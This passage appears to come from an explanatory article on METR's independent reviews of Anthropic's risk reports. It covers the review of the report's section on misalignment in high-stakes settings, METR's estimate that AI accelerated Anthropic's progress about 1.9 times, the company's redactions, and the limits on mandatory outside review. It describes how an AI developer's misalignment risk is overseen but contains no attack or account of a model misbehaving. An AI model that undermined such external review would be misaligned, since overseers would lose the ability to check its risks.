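METR's review of that part of the report was fairly light. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that they relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. A week later, Mowshowitz summed up the verdict in a heading, saying that METR questioned the report's method but affirmed that the risk was low.

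Anthropic had already agreed to give METR better access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would be able to use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quoted a security specialist who called the arrangement a real step but thought six people could not audit a leading AI company. He argued that they would spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents and would inevitably miss things.

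#### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR's November review came from a separate, much deeper investigation that had begun before the six staff got their access. Over 11 weeks, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported the main estimate, that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a combined measure of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

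The investigation also showed why METR had been wary of surveys. Staff who used the most capable internal model said that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Individual productivity is different from the company's overall progress, but anyone relying on the survey alone would have greatly overestimated how much faster Anthropic was moving.

The estimate of 1.9 is very close to the doubled rate of progress in version 3.4's research threshold, and the interval extends well to either side. The estimate alone cannot settle whether the threshold was crossed, because METR compared Anthropic's progress with Anthropic's own earlier rate, and the policy defines the normal rate somewhat differently. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the official review. Mowshowitz quoted her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that, from her reading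 of the report and the policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Nobody outside the company can tell whether METR's work changed Anthropic's assessment. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of its safety work, had already said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would soon report where it stood against the policy.

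However, readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic did let METR publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. In a reply in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what was driving the speedup would help other companies go faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive.

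His reason is plausible, and it would apply to almost any good evidence about this risk. The public may therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, which is better than relying only on Anthropic's. METR added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain, so other experts might well have reached different conclusions.

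The policy does not guarantee a review like this one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz read it. Review is compulsory only for some reports on models past the research threshold, and Anthropic decides which models have passed it. GovAI had warned in the spring that the company would in effect be "grading its own homework", and suggested that it promise to work with new review organisations to give people a reason to found them. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. If Anthropic had not invited METR to review its work, the company's own answer to that question would have helped determine whether anyone outside checked that answer.
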